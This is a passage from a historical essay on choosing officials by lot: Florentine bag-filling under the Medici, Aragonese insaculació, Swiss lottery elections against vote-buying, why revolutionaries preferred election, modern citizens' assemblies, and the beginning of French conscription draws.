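Tanzini argues that chance had almost disappeared from this system. Officials kept drawing from a bag until it was empty, so the lot decided only the order in which names came up. On this view, a citizen whose name was not drawn in April had lost very little, since his slip was still in the bag for June. There were about 150 posts a year, so the 1,069 men approved in 1411 could all have served in about seven years if nobody had served twice.

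In practice some men served many times, one as many as 18, while others died waiting. The city was supposed to hold new scrutinies about every five years, but these did not cancel the old bags. Officials often merged old bags with new ones, and in the early fifteenth century they drew the names of more and more dead men. Still, a man whose slip remained in a bag had a chance of office for years, which was more consolation than a losing candidate gets in most elections.

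Secrecy may have helped too. Citizens were not supposed to know whose names were in the bags, so a man the commission had rejected could go on hoping that his slip had not been drawn yet. About four nominees in five failed the scrutiny, but this uncertainty probably made it easier to bear than an open vote.

The merchant and chronicler Giovanni Villani, writing around 1340, praised the reform for giving the city a "tranquil and peaceful" government. Stefani likewise thought it kept factions out. Leonardo Bruni, who wrote a history of Florence in the early 1400s, thought that most of the men chosen by lot were unfit for office. He blamed the long delay between approval and service, arguing that people choose carefully when they are filling a post immediately but less carefully when the appointment is distant and uncertain. He thought the delay also weakened the desire to excel, since a man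 whose name was already in the bag no longer had to prove himself. Bruni preferred the Roman practice of making candidates compete each time.

Bruni was right about the delay, since the commission of 1431 could hardly have known what sort of prior a boy of 19 would be at 40. But a bad prior could do only limited harm, because he had eight colleagues and left after two months. Bruni's remedy would also have brought back the contests that Villani was glad to be rid of and, as Tanzini points out, favoured men who already had the experience and connections to do well in them.

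Tanzini is probably too quick to dismiss the order of the draw, which could matter a great deal when the city was divided. In September 1433 the Signoria happened to include friends of the Albizzi family, and it banished their rival, the banker Cosimo de' Medici. A year later the draw produced a Signoria that included friends of the Medici, and it helped bring Cosimo back and exile the leader of the Albizzi. A different order could have left Cosimo abroad for much longer.

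### How the Medici kept the lottery and chose the names

Cosimo owed much of his power to lending the city money. Florence had been fighting expensive wars against Milan and Lucca, and between 1430 and 1432 he lent it 155,887 florins, almost three times as much as the next largest lender. The government that banished him accused him of trying to manipulate the selection of officeholders, among other things (Belloc, Galbiati and Drago, 2024, *The Medici's Quiet Coup*). He certainly manipulated it after his exile, whether or not he had done so before.

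He had precedents. Since the 1340s the city had sometimes used officials called *accoppiatori* to preselect candidates. From about 1387, half of the priors from the major guilds came from a special small bag, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men the ruling group trusted. Brown University notes that the notary had to draw fewer slips from this bag to fill a seat. The people who chose the names had evidently avoided men who would prove ineligible.

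After 1434 the men in office named a special commission, which took over the scrutiny. The bags for the two colleges stayed with the friars, and the accoppiatori filled them as the commission directed. For the Signoria, however, the accoppiatori now had wide discretion over which approved names went into the bags, and they kept these bags themselves. Unlike the examiners in Athens, the accoppiatori worked before the draw, so they could decide who had a chance of being drawn.

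A faction that filled the bags could dominate the government without cheating at the draw, so an observer who watched every draw would see nothing wrong. Suppose two factions are equally strong among the approved citizens. A fair draw gives the first faction a majority of the nine seats half the time, and it will win all six governments in a year only about once in 64 years. Now suppose the first faction fills the bags and makes four in every five names its own. If the nine draws are independent, it will win a majority 98 percent of the time and all six governments in about 89 percent of years.

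Belloc and colleagues tested whether something like this happened. They combined records of the draws from 1393 to 1479 with a list of which families supported or opposed the Medici in 1426 and tax surveys of household wealth from 1427, 1457 and 1480. They then checked whether each family's members were drawn unusually often or unusually rarely. Before 1427, the few families with unusual results whose loyalties are known came from both sides. Between 1427 and 1456, every family of known loyalty that was drawn unusually often supported the Medici. The same was true between 1457 and 1479, and in that period every family of known loyalty that was drawn unusually rarely opposed them.

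This may explain some of Zanobi's bad luck. Another Strozzi, Lorenzo, one of the city's largest lenders, appears in the study among the Medici's opponents.

Surprisingly, the number of families in office rose under the Medici, from 387 before 1427 to 437 in the next period, and 145 newcomers held about a fifth of the seats. Many of them were rich families who had been paying heavy taxes without sharing power. Belloc and colleagues suggest that Cosimo kept the old institutions because seizing all the offices would have lost him both support and tax revenue. The regime also put in the names of boys too young to serve, as a sign that they might one day belong to the elite, so the lottery could still give people hope even though it was no longer impartial between the factions.

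The study also tests whether holding office made men richer. It ranks heads of household from poorest to richest on a scale of 100 and compares those who had served more terms with those who had served fewer. Each extra term was associated with a rank about 1.1 places higher in 1427, 2.8 in 1457 and 4.5 in 1480.

Rich or able men may have served more often, so for the early period the study also used the number of times a man's slip was drawn, which it treats as random. By this measure, an extra term before 1427 brought a gain of only 0.07 places, but the estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with a gain of up to about 2.5 places. For the later periods, the study adjusted for a man's wealth at the previous survey, which was possible for only 200 men in one period and 280 in the other. The figure for 1457 held up, but the one for 1480 fell from 3.5 to 2.3, evidently because some of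 the later officeholders had been rich to begin with.

Interest on loans to the city is more direct evidence of how men could profit. Medici supporters and other lenders received about the same rate before 1434, but in 1440 and 1441 the supporters received about five percentage points more. The comparison uses 159 loans from only 28 people, so a few generous contracts could account for much of the difference. By the same study's estimate, officeholders diverted roughly 40,000 florins a year, equal to between 6 and 23 percent of what the city raised in forced loans in the years with available figures. This assumes that a third of the link between office and wealth came from exploiting public money, a share the study does not measure directly. The evidence that the Medici controlled who held office is much stronger than the evidence about how much office paid.

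After the Medici fell in 1494, the Florentines set up a Great Council of more than 3,000 members, which from 1495 chose officials through electors instead of returning to an unrigged draw. A man could join if the notary had ever drawn his name, or a close relative's, for one of the top offices. The Medici restored the draw under their own control in 1512 and abolished the Signoria in 1532, when Florence became a duchy.

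### Bags in the Crown of Aragon

The kings of Aragon also ruled Catalonia, Valencia and Majorca, and in many of their towns the outgoing magistrates named their own successors. Families who lost control of a council could be shut out for years, and some fought in the streets to regain it. The remedy was *insaculació* (Spanish *insaculación*), which means "putting into a bag". A few towns had tried versions of it since 1370. Bernabeu Borja (2017), in *L'arbitratge regi a la ciutat de Xátiva*, shows that Xàtiva, near Valencia, went through several election procedures from 1416 while its leading families feuded. None of them worked, and in 1427 King Alfonso granted the town the first royal privilege of insaculació. Zaragoza followed in 1441, Girona in 1457 and Barcelona's council in 1498.

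Torres describes the procedure in Girona in *El municipi de la casa d'Àustria*. Magistrates listed the men fit for each office. They rolled each name inside a tube of wax, put the tubes in separate bags for the upper, middle and lower ranks of citizens, and locked the bags in a box with four different locks. On New Year's Day they tipped the tubes into a basin of water, and a boy under ten picked out the names of the year's officials.

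A draw alone had already failed to stop favouritism in Girona. In 1437 the queen, governing for her absent husband, introduced a lottery but let the outgoing magistrates write the lists of candidates. They made the lists as short as possible, so their friends kept winning. In 1446 she gave the task to nine commissioners drawn by lot from the outgoing council. Feuds and protests by artisans continued, and the reform of 1457 raised the number of artisans in the lower rank's bag from 36 to about 100. The council accepted it by 26 votes to 19 under pressure from the king's lieutenant, while about thirty councillors stayed away.

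The factions disliked losing control but had reason to accept the bags. A family with several names in them could expect office every few years without a fight, and its rivals could not keep it out for good. The king wanted quieter towns, and granting the bags also gave him influence, because he could then claim a right to inspect them. Families often invited him to intervene, hoping he would take their side.

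It is less clear that drawing names from bags brought peace. Chroniclers claimed that a feud between two noble families around Girona killed almost a thousand people in under thirty years in the early sixteenth century, well after the reform. The same few families also kept taking turns in office, without needing to rig the draw, because most of the names in the upper bags were theirs.

Torras i Ribé traces the kings' growing control in Aragon itself in *La desnaturalización del procedimiento insaculatorio en los municipios aragoneses bajo los Austrias*. In 1485 the council of Zaragoza used an old privilege to execute a constable. King Ferdinand had one of its leading magistrates executed in return, and late in 1487 he seized the bags. He filled the city's offices himself until 1506, when he restored the draw but kept for life the right to revise the bags. He also intervened in several other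 towns, always on the grounds that factions were misgoverning them.

Royal interference then eased for several decades. After an uprising in Aragon in 1591, Philip II looked for a more systematic method and asked the jurist Martín Miravete how to stop towns from filling their bags without royal commissioners. Miravete reported in 1596 that some towns had written privileges, but most of those that filled their own bags relied on ancient custom. He advised against imposing a change on all of them at once. Instead, he recommended that ministers wait for a good opportunity in each town and get it to ask for a commissioner, or at least consent to one. The commissioner could then stay on as the town's "protector and superintendent".

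The government seems to have acted quickly. Officials drew up a list of 35 places with the dates of their draws, and by 1604 the royal council for Aragon was describing the new system as routine. Every ten years a commissioner came and decided whose names went into the bags, and the town still drew its officials from those bags. By the end of the century most Aragonese towns used this system.

A commissioner from outside may have treated the local factions more evenly than they treated each other, since he had no relatives there to promote. But he worked for the king, and a townsman the king distrusted could now be excluded before the draw. Towns could accept this more easily than a royal governor because local men still held the offices and nobody knew in advance which of them would be drawn. Cosimo's supporters had offered the Florentines a similar arrangement.

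## Swiss republics: lots against vote-buying and family rule

In the seventeenth century the Swiss Confederacy was a loose alliance of thirteen small states, or cantons, with allies and subject territories. Mellina and Dupuis (2019), in *Tirage au sort et démocratie*, list eight of these republics that began to use lots in elections between 1640 and 1718, mostly to discourage vote-buying. Usually voters or councillors chose a shortlist and a draw decided the winner. They made a new list for each vacancy, so nobody could fill the bags with names years ahead, as the Medici had.

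Basel and Zurich were alike in many ways, but only Basel adopted the lot. *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost 2025) describes both as Protestant textile towns of 10,000 to 15,000 people where only guild members could hold office. Each had a great council that seldom met, a small council that ran daily business, and a secret council of about a dozen men who in effect governed. Councillors generally served for life, and when one died the others chose his successor, mostly by open vote. A few families gradually took over. By 1666 the Burckhardts held three of the four most important posts in Basel, and in 1713 Zurich's council scribe claimed that a seat cost 1,000 to 1,500 pounds in bribes.

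### Why Basel reformed and Zurich did not

Basel began with a milder remedy. From 1688 councillors voted in secret, and before each election a random third of them were excluded. A candidate could no longer know which of the men he had paid would vote.

Suppose that 60 men may vote. Before 1688 a candidate had to buy 31 of them to be certain of winning. Under the new rule only 40 of them, chosen by lot, vote, and he needs 21. If he still buys 31 men, he has about a 54 percent chance of winning, but if he buys 36 his chance is about 98 percent. Geweke and Rost report that candidates often responded to the rule by bribing more people and watching them more closely, which they could do despite the secret ballot because the members of such a small elite depended on one another. A candidate who promised to pay only the men who kept their vote might even have saved money, since with 36 promises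 he would have paid 24 bribes on average instead of 31.

In 1691 merchants on Basel's great council backed a revolt against the small council. The revolt failed to dislodge the leading families, but the small council conceded the power to make laws to the great council. In 1714 a group of clergymen asked the great council to make the final choice of officials by lot. The council did nothing until a scandal in December 1717. According to Mellina, Dupuis and Chollet, in *Tirage au sort et politique*, there were too many ballots in an election for one of the four top posts because somebody had forged some. Two months later the great council adopted the lot for political offices, and even for pastors and university professors. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli, who lived there, wrote that the city would never have taken this step without extreme necessity.

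Zurich seemed just as ready for reform. Its citizens rose up in 1713 over corruption and an unpopular war. The great council discussed drawing lots, but a majority voted against it. The council settled for secret ballots for some posts and a rule that members of the small council could not actively run a trading business.

Geweke and Rost attribute much of the difference to the clergy. Zurich's pastors supported the government, which had just won the war, and preached against the reformers' taste for innovation. The councillors also stood together, while the citizens wanted different things and quarrelled as the talks went on. In Basel the councillors themselves were divided. The lawmaking power won in 1691 made the reform possible there, but it cannot explain why Zurich refused, because Zurich's great council had similar power and used it to reject selection by lot.

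### One chance in three, then one in six

Mellina and colleagues describe the 1718 procedure for a meeting of 180 councillors. Each man put on a glove and drew a ball from a bag. The 120 who drew black balls took no further part. The other 60 drew white balls with numbers that sorted them into three groups of 20, and each group elected one candidate by secret ballot. Officials put the three names into capsules in one bag. A second bag held three capsules, one with the title of the vacant office and two with blank slips. The mayor and the senior guild master each drew a capsule and opened it at the same moment, and the man whose name came out together with the title won the post. Afterwards they opened the remaining capsules to show that nobody had cheated. From 1740 there were six groups and six candidates.

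Suppose a post was worth 1,500 pounds to a candidate. If he could be sure of buying it, he might spend almost that much on bribes. After 1718, buying one group's nomination gave him one chance in three, worth 500 pounds on average, and after 1740 it gave him one chance in six, worth 250. He also had to pay before he knew which men would be in which group, or whether they would vote at all. If the number of voters stayed the same, the 1740 change helped him in one way, because each group shrank from 20 men to 10 and a majority fell from 11 votes to 6.

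A family that would accept any of its friends in office could try to capture all the nominations. A faction with 60 percent of the voters would win every office in a plain majority vote. If the voters were split at random into three groups of 20, it would win about 81 percent of the offices, and with six groups of 10 about 73 percent, assuming tied groups are equally likely to go either way. The lot would therefore keep the largest faction ahead but give its rivals roughly a fifth to a quarter of the posts.

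### Basel after 1718

To find out whether this happened, Geweke and Rost collected records of 1,202 politicians in the two cities between 1666 and 1794. They used a concentration index to measure how far a few families dominated each council, squaring each surname's percentage of the seats and adding up the squares. The index for Basel's 13-member secret council would be 769 if all the members had different surnames, and 1,479 if four were Burckhardts and the other nine all had different surnames.

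They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in Basel with the change in Zurich over the same years. If family power fell equally in both cities, they would attribute none of the decline to the lottery. They compared each decade with 1708–1717, the last decade before the reform, and adjusted for wars, revolts, famines and epidemics.

| Basel compared with Zurich | Before 1718 | After 1718 |
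|---|---|---|
| Family concentration, secret council | Similar or higher | Consistently lower |
| Family concentration, small council | No consistent difference | Lower from 1728, by a smaller amount |
| Merchants' share of the secret council | Similar or lower | Generally higher |
| Trade and trade taxes per person | Similar | Higher |
| Infrastructure spending per person | Rising slightly | Clearly higher only after 1740 |

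Rentiers, who lived on investments and property, lost ground to the merchants, as did officers and career officials. One rentier, Colonel Isaak Burckhardt, complained about "all those miserable merchants who are our Kings". Merchants gained few extra seats on the small council, but they rose from it to the secret council more often. Craftsmen did no better than before. Geweke and Rost think fewer men prepared for a career in government once a draw could end it. A merchant who lost the draw still had his business.

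Geweke and Rost tested whether growing trade had put merchants into office, rather than merchants in office increasing trade. They pretended that the draw among three had begun 20 years earlier and the draw among six 30 years earlier. The apparent effects on trade and spending shrank, vanished or turned negative, as they should if the real dates mattered. Basel also signed more trade treaties and paid for more public works after 1718, although no comparable collection of documents survives for Zurich.

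Geweke and Rost stress that Basel did not adopt the lot at random, so whatever led the city to reform may also have helped its merchants. Zurich's rule of 1713 discouraged active traders from joining its small council, so some of the gap between the cities in merchants' share of office may be due to that rule and not to Basel's lottery. Another difference is that Basel admitted 1,643 new citizens between 1696 and 1798, while Zurich admitted two in the whole eighteenth century. Basel's larger merchants were also already prospering. Their average trade tax rose from 27 grams of gold in 1650 to 57 in 1725 and 75 in 1759.

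The records span more than a century but compare only two cities, so anything else that happened only in Basel could have produced the same pattern. The result for family concentration is the most convincing, because one would expect it from the voting rules. The link to trade is weaker, since it depends on what the new councillors did and most of the growth came after 1740. The comparison does show that a city could choose its government partly by lot for eighty years without economic decline, and that rule by a few families could be reversed.

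### Bern's shared offices

A closed circle of patrician families ruled the city of Bern and a large countryside. They competed hardest to govern the bailiwicks, rural districts that could make their governors rich. In a chapter of Chollet and Fontaine's *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe (XVIe–XXIe siècles)* (2017), the historian Nadir Weber explains that the families treated these governorships as a "collective good" to share as equally as possible among themselves.

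From 1710 they drew lots for the bailiwicks. Mellina and colleagues report that officials sorted the bailiwicks into four classes by income. A man who won one of the richest had to wait twelve years to enter another draw, while the winner of one of the poorest waited three. Anyone who had gone ten years without success could take a bailiwick of the lowest class. These rules made the lottery rather like taking turns. The British envoy Abraham Stanyan wrote in 1714 that if the less deserving man won, "'tis Fortune's doing, and no Body can be blamed". He expected the powerful families to abolish the draw, but the city made it permanent in 1718.

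Under rules of 1722, ten councillors picked by lot each nominated a candidate for a seat on Bern's small council, and a vote cut the list to four. The four then drew two gold balls and two silver ones, and the council voted between the two men who drew gold. Albrecht von Haller, one of Europe's most famous scientists, had failed to win a seat nine times by 1774, five of them because he drew silver. He told a friend that he heard the voice of God in the draw and that the colour of his ball had not quickened his pulse. Losing votes hurt him more, and he eventually stopped standing as his vote totals fell. He also doubted that the lot reduced intrigue, because a candidate needed just as much support to reach the last four as to win an ordinary vote.

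Dupuis (2021), in *Expériences de tirage au sort en Suisse, 17ème-19ème siècles*, proposed the term "distributive aristocracy", mentioned earlier for Rome, for Swiss governments like this one. They shared out privileges within a small group and also used the lot to keep powerful families from choosing their own relatives. In Bern, about a fifth of the eligible families sat on the councils at the end of the seventeenth century and nearly a third a hundred years later, partly because there were fewer eligible families. In the 1740s, opponents of the government asked for a draw for great council seats among all eligible citizens, without success.

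### Glarus draws from everyone

In the mountain canton of Glarus, male citizens met once a year in an assembly, the *Landsgemeinde*, to debate the canton's affairs and elect officials by show of hands. Candidates bought votes with feasts, drink and presents. The canton banned this in 1540, but someone wrote in the margin of the ban that it counted for less than nothing. Later the canton charged new officials a fee and gave a third of it to the voters, which more or less legalised vote-buying.

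In 1640 the Protestant part of the canton added a lottery, which its richest citizen had proposed. The assembly elected eight candidates for each post, four from the centre of the canton and two each from the north and the south. A child then handed them eight identical boxes, one containing the gold ball that won the post and the others silver balls. The draw did not apply to the head of the canton. A chronicler gave as the reason for the change that a rich man had ruined himself buying votes. The lottery mainly protected rich candidates from having to outspend one another, because a candidate would spend less for a one-in-eight chance, while the fee still kept poor men out.

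The draw was not always honest. In 1764 the assembly had to forbid candidates to swap balls. Johann Zwicky won the post of deputy head five times running, though each draw had three candidates and his chance of winning five fair draws in a row was 1 in 243. The neighbouring canton of Schwyz introduced a similar lottery in 1692 but banned it in 1718 and set a bounty of 100 ducats on anyone who proposed it again.

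In 1791 the Protestant assembly of Glarus went much further and voted to fill several posts by drawing lots among all its citizens aged sixteen or over, about 5,000 men, whether or not they wanted office. The procedure was modelled on a draw for French school scholarships. Officials put every name into one rotating drum, probably a butter churn, and an equal number of slips into another. They drew from both together until eight names had been matched with numbered slips, and a second draw chose among those eight. The first round of appointments took three days.

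Few winners could afford to serve. Heinrich Ries, a farmer, drew the post of governor of Werdenberg, but taking it up would have cost him about 5,500 florins, or 25,000 days' wages. About 5,000 florins of this would have gone to the citizens, at one florin each. Ries sold the post to a magistrate. In 1791 the man who drew the office of chancellor sold it for 4,000 florins.

Dupuis sees the reform as a claim by ordinary citizens to a share of the common wealth, encouraged by the assembly's tradition and by new ideas of natural rights. They got money from it, but hardly any power. The canton could itself have auctioned the chancellor's post and given every citizen four-fifths of a florin, instead of drawing lots for it. Perhaps the citizens enjoyed the gamble. A French traveller who watched a draw in 1820 found the whole population excited.

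By then reformers elsewhere in Switzerland had attacked the lot for disregarding merit. In Glarus people also associated it with the sale of offices, and the canton's 1836 constitution abolished both, along with appointments for life.

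## Why elections displaced the lot after the eighteenth century

In the mid-eighteenth century, Montesquieu and Rousseau both called the lot the democratic way to fill offices. Within forty years, American and French revolutionaries who had read them built governments on election and hardly discussed drawing lots. Sintomer (2023), in *The Government of Chance*, calls this disappearance a "historical enigma".

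Montesquieu, in *Spirit of Laws* (1748), wrote much as Aristotle had that "suffrage by lot is natural to democracy" and that choice is natural to aristocracy. He reasoned that a draw offends nobody and gives every citizen some hope of serving his country. But he also called the lot "in itself defective" and admired the Athenians for correcting it with examinations and audits, which he thought must have discouraged unqualified men from putting their names in.

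Rousseau, in the chapter *Elections* of *The Social Contract* (1762), accepted Montesquieu's conclusion but said of his arguments, "These are not reasons." In a real democracy, he wrote, office is "a burdensome charge", and it would be unjust to impose it on one person rather than another. Manin, in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), explains that for Rousseau the people as sovereign should make only general laws that treat everyone alike, and naming a particular person as treasurer is not a general law. If the people elect their officials, they must first pass an electoral law and then choose someone, so they may write the law with that person in mind. Drawing lots avoids this problem because the people only pass the law and nobody chooses the official.

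Neither man was campaigning for the lot. Rousseau thought it would do little harm in a real democracy, where everyone would be equal in morals and talents, but he added that such a democracy was "only an ideal". So it is not very surprising that the founders declined to draw their rulers from the whole population. Manin finds it harder to explain why they never seriously considered a draw with safeguards, such as the vetting used in Florence. John Adams noted in his long study of past republics that Athens and Florence had drawn lots, but did not comment further. In 1793 Montgilbert, a member of the French Convention, proposed replacing elections with lots because he considered lots more equal, but his proposal led to no significant debate.

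### Large states and missing statistics

The simplest explanation, that lots suited small cities but not large states, does not fit all the evidence. The historian Patrice Gueniffey, whom Manin cites, argues that people accept officials chosen by lot only where everyone knows everyone, the work is simple and citizens are much alike. The towns of colonial New England fit this description well, yet as far as Manin could discover they always elected their officials. Large states could also have used lots. England and Wales had only about 280,000 voters in 1754, and officials could have drawn names in each district and then drawn again from those names.

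Size did, however, weaken one argument for the lot, which was that a citizen who lost a draw could reasonably expect a turn later. Sintomer's *From Deliberative to Radical Democracy* reports that nearly 70 percent of Athenian citizens over thirty served on the council at least once. If England had drawn 500 members of parliament every year from its 280,000 voters, each voter would have had about a 5 percent chance of serving in thirty years.

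A large state needed another reason to draw lots. The usual one today is that a large random group resembles the population. If 60 percent of a country's people are farmers, a random draw of 500 people will be between 55 and 65 percent farmers about 98 times in 100. Sintomer argues that nobody could have defended the lot this way in 1789, because the representative sample was not invented until the late nineteenth century. Mirabeau, a leader of the early French Revolution, wanted an assembly that resembled the nation as a small map resembles the land, but he did not know that a lottery could produce one.

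Jacob Bernoulli had already proved, in a book published in 1713, that large draws tend to resemble the pool, but people did not yet think of applying the result to parliaments. Pollsters adopted samples in the 1930s, and organisers of political panels did so only in the 1970s. This delay weakens Sintomer's explanation. The explanation also does not cover the New England towns, which were small enough for people to take turns in office.

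### Consent, class and reason

Manin considers consent the most important reason. The English, American and French revolutionaries all held that people owe obedience only to a government they have agreed to. The idea had medieval roots, since kings had long summoned elected representatives to approve taxes so that the king could tell voters they had agreed to pay. Citizens can consent to holding a draw but have no say in who wins it, whereas in an election they agree to the method and also choose the winner. People who voted for the loser did not choose the winner either, but they did at least have a say, which Elster's disappointed loser complains of never having had.

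Manin calls his argument "somewhat conjectural" because the founders never openly compared the two methods. Mellina (2021), in *Le sort ou la raison*, looked for people who did and found them in Swiss parliamentary debates, pamphlets and letters from 1798 to 1831. Consent mattered to them but was secondary. On his account, the modern revolutions brought in a way of thinking that valued reason, merit and deliberate choice, and rejected a "blind" procedure that nobody could control. Earlier Swiss politicians had liked the lot's blindness because it meant bribery could not influence the result.

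A short exchange at the American constitutional convention supports Mellina. James Madison's notes for 24 July 1787, reprinted in Teaching American History's *CC Day 50*, record that James Wilson of Pennsylvania suggested drawing up to fifteen members of the national legislature by lot to elect the president. They would withdraw at once and stay together until they had chosen, so that nobody had time for intrigue. Manin says that Wilson based the idea on Venice and that it provoked no discussion, but three delegates did discuss it briefly. Elbridge Gerry said it left too much to chance, since the lot might fall on unworthy men. Rufus King objected that "we ought to be governed by reason, not by chance" and worried that most of the electors might come from one state. Gouverneur Morris replied that this was extremely unlikely, and that chance was better than intrigue.

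Morris was right about the odds. The Constitution gave the first Congress 65 representatives and 26 senators. If fifteen of these 91 members had been drawn by lot, the chance of eight or more coming from the same state would have been about 1 in 30,000. The convention put off the question, and Wilson said he would rather have the people elect the president.

Nobody in this exchange complained that a draw lacked consent. But the exchange isn't a fair test of Manin's thesis, because the pool consisted of legislators who already held their seats by other means. A proposal to draw the president from the whole population might well have prompted that objection.

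Another explanation is that the founders wanted an elite. Manin shows that they expected representatives to be richer, more talented and more virtuous than their voters. James Harrington, an English republican of the 1650s whom they read, had written that in any group of twenty men about a third will be wiser than the rest, and that the others will soon recognise them and follow. Wanting an elite is a good reason not to draw from everyone, but a draw among rich men would also have produced one. Mellina points out that politicians of the time knew well that aristocratic republics used the lot in this way. If the founders rejected the lot because it was too democratic, their more radical opponents should have demanded it, yet hardly anyone but Montgilbert did. Manin's answer is that the radicals were too attached to consent.

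Enlightened reformers went on using lots for a while, which weakens Mellina's own explanation, that people came to distrust blind chance. In 1798 French-backed revolutionaries replaced the old Swiss Confederacy with the Helvetic Republic, a single state based on popular sovereignty. Its constitution used lots in electing the executive, the Directory, and in deciding which representatives would leave office. The settlement that Napoleon imposed in 1803 kept the lot. Several cantons used it until 1830, and Glarus until 1836. Distrust of chance can explain why the Swiss eventually gave up the lot, but it took more than thirty years to prevail.

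Consent and distrust of chance are the two most convincing explanations, and they seem to explain different decisions. Consent best explains why the founders would not give national power to people nobody had elected. It explains less well why they also decided against drawing lots among elected men, since such a lottery would have left the voters' choice intact. Distrust of chance, which was King's objection, explains that decision better.

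### Draws among the elected

Americans did use such a draw once their new government began work. The Constitution put a third of the Senate up for election every two years, so some of the first senators had to accept a term of two or four years instead of six. The Green Papers explains that the twenty senators formed three groups, with senators from the same state in different groups, and one man from each group drew a slip from a box. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Stories*, Tristram Dalton of Massachusetts drew "Number One" on 15 May 1789, which meant that he and six others would have to leave or seek re-election within two years.

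French politicians used lots for much longer. Cirone and Van Coppenolle (2019), in *Bridging the Gap*, trace the practice to the revolutionary assembly of 1789, which divided its 1,200 members by lot into groups called bureaux. Frequent draws were supposed to stop cliques from forming. Under the Third Republic, which began in 1870, deputies drew lots each year to divide the roughly 580 members of the lower house into 11 bureaux. Each bureau met for a few hours, chose three members of the budget committee and dissolved. The committee was as influential as the cabinet and lasted longer, since cabinets fell every eight months on average.

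Cirone and Van Coppenolle compared committee members with the rest of the house. Landowners and owners of capital, such as factories, made up between 10 and 30 percent of deputies but on average less than 10 percent of the committee. Younger, middle-class and centrist deputies did better. In 1910 the deputies voted 300 to 196 against keeping the draw, and after that the parties filled the seats from their own lists. Landowners and factory owners became more likely to be chosen, while deputies who had recently changed party became less likely. The comparison covers only one term before the reform and one after it, so other changes in those years may account for some of the difference.

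Cirone and Van Coppenolle argue that politicians accept lots while parties are weak, because a draw protects everybody from factions, and abolish them once parties are strong enough to want to reward loyalty with seats. As evidence, they show that Conservatives, Progressives and Socialists, whose groups were small but well organised, were the most likely to vote for abolition. The larger, looser Radical groups were mostly less likely to do so.

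Arithmetic could also explain that vote. Socialists held 19 percent of the seats in 1910, so a typical bureau of 53 deputies would have contained about ten of them. If each bureau chose by majority, the Socialists could have lost in all eleven bureaus, whereas a proportional share of the 33 committee seats would have given them six. The old nobles of Genoa had faced the same problem, because a large random group usually has the same majority as the pool. Small French parties therefore had a reason to end the draw whether or not they were well organised, and the Socialist leader Jean Jaurès defended the reform as a guarantee for minorities.

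Parliaments in Germany, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands also divided their members by lot in the nineteenth century. German parties had abolished the practice by 1893. For the Dutch parliament, *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform* (Zubek and van der Togt, 2025) stresses a different motive, the need for committees that could supply better information. This is plausible because members have little time to become experts when their group changes with every draw.

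### Citizens' assemblies

Lots returned to politics in the 1970s as a way of consulting the public. Peter Dienel tested "planning cells" in Germany in the winter of 1972–73, and Ned Crosby created a similar "citizen jury" in the United States in 1974. Sintomer notes that both were social scientists who at first had no party or movement behind them. The participants, usually one or two dozen, heard from competing experts, discussed a question in small groups and made recommendations.

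In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of citizens chosen by lot to propose a new way of electing the provincial parliament. Organisers wrote to about 23,000 people picked at random from the voters' list, and about 1,700, or 7 percent, said they were interested. From those who then came to a meeting, the organisers drew one man and one woman for each of the 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members. In a 2005 referendum, nearly 58 percent of voters supported the assembly's proposal, but the government had required 60 percent.

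Most organisers now use a similar two-stage draw, inviting people at random and then drawing among those who accept, with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. The quotas correct some of the bias from drawing among volunteers. If graduates accept twice as often as everyone else, a quota can still hold them to their share of the population. But organisers cannot set quotas for traits they haven't measured, so people who enjoy politics or have free weekends may still be overrepresented. In this respect an assembly is closer to an Athenian draw among volunteers than to a true random sample.

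Most assemblies can only advise. Sintomer explains that governments usually set them up to supplement elected parliaments and to find out what the public would think if it had time to study a question. Manin's point about consent still applies, because voters who dislike an assembly's decision cannot remove its members at the next election. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters gave their consent in a referendum the following year, when 66 percent agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

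Assemblies have multiplied since then, but Youngs finds in *Citizen Participation and Mainstream Politics* that linking them to the rest of politics remains difficult. In *Attending a Citizens' Assembly in Paris*, Pope describes a French assembly of 185 people on end-of-life care. About three-quarters of its members voted in 2023 to allow some form of assisted dying. The lower house of parliament passed a bill to allow it only in May 2025, by 305 to 199, and the bill then had to go to the Senate. France held another national assembly in 2025, on how to organise children's days and school terms, and its members could again only make recommendations.

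## Conscription lotteries with paid substitutes: France and the American Civil War

In the 1860s about 314,000 Frenchmen a year reached the age for military service, and the army wanted roughly a third of them. General Vinoy, in *L'armée française en 1873*, counted 1,245,000 recruits from 3,775,504 registered men over twelve annual call-ups. France chose its recruits by lot because a term of six or seven years was a burden that people could not easily share. Training everybody for a short time, as Prussia set out to do, was expensive, and many French officers preferred soldiers who stayed for years. Letting local officials pick the men would have invited bribery. The United States also drew lots in 1863, when volunteers ran short in the Civil War. Both countries let men who were selected pay to avoid serving.

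A French law of 1798 declared that "every Frenchman is a soldier". Callister (2026), in *Every Frenchman is a Soldier*, explains that its drafters wanted every man of twenty, whatever his rank, to run the same risk of selection. They never meant every man to serve, since that would have taken breadwinners from their families and skilled workers from their employers. Napoleon then gave richer men ways out, including officer schools, university study and eventually substitution, or paying another man to serve in one's place. *Some Opinions on Exemption from Military Service in Nineteenth-Century Europe* (1968) quotes his reason, that a people with unequal fortunes must leave the rich free to have themselves replaced. In a separate study of one department, Callister found that the army lost more men to legal exemptions than to open evasion.

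Napoleon's ever larger call-ups made conscription hated. The restored monarchy abolished it in 1814 but reintroduced it under another name in 1818.

### From the urn to the barracks

The law of 10 March 1818 relied first on volunteers and let the government call up at most 40,000 men a year to fill any shortfall. Welman (2020), in *Les Français et la loi Niel*, describes the procedure. The government divided the year's total in proportion to population among departments, then districts, then cantons (groups of communes). Mayors listed the young men of the right age. On the day of the draw, an official called the sub-prefect had the list read aloud in public and heard objections. Each man then drew a number from an urn, or a parent drew for him if he was away, and a clerk wrote it beside his name. Low numbers were called "bad" and high numbers "good".

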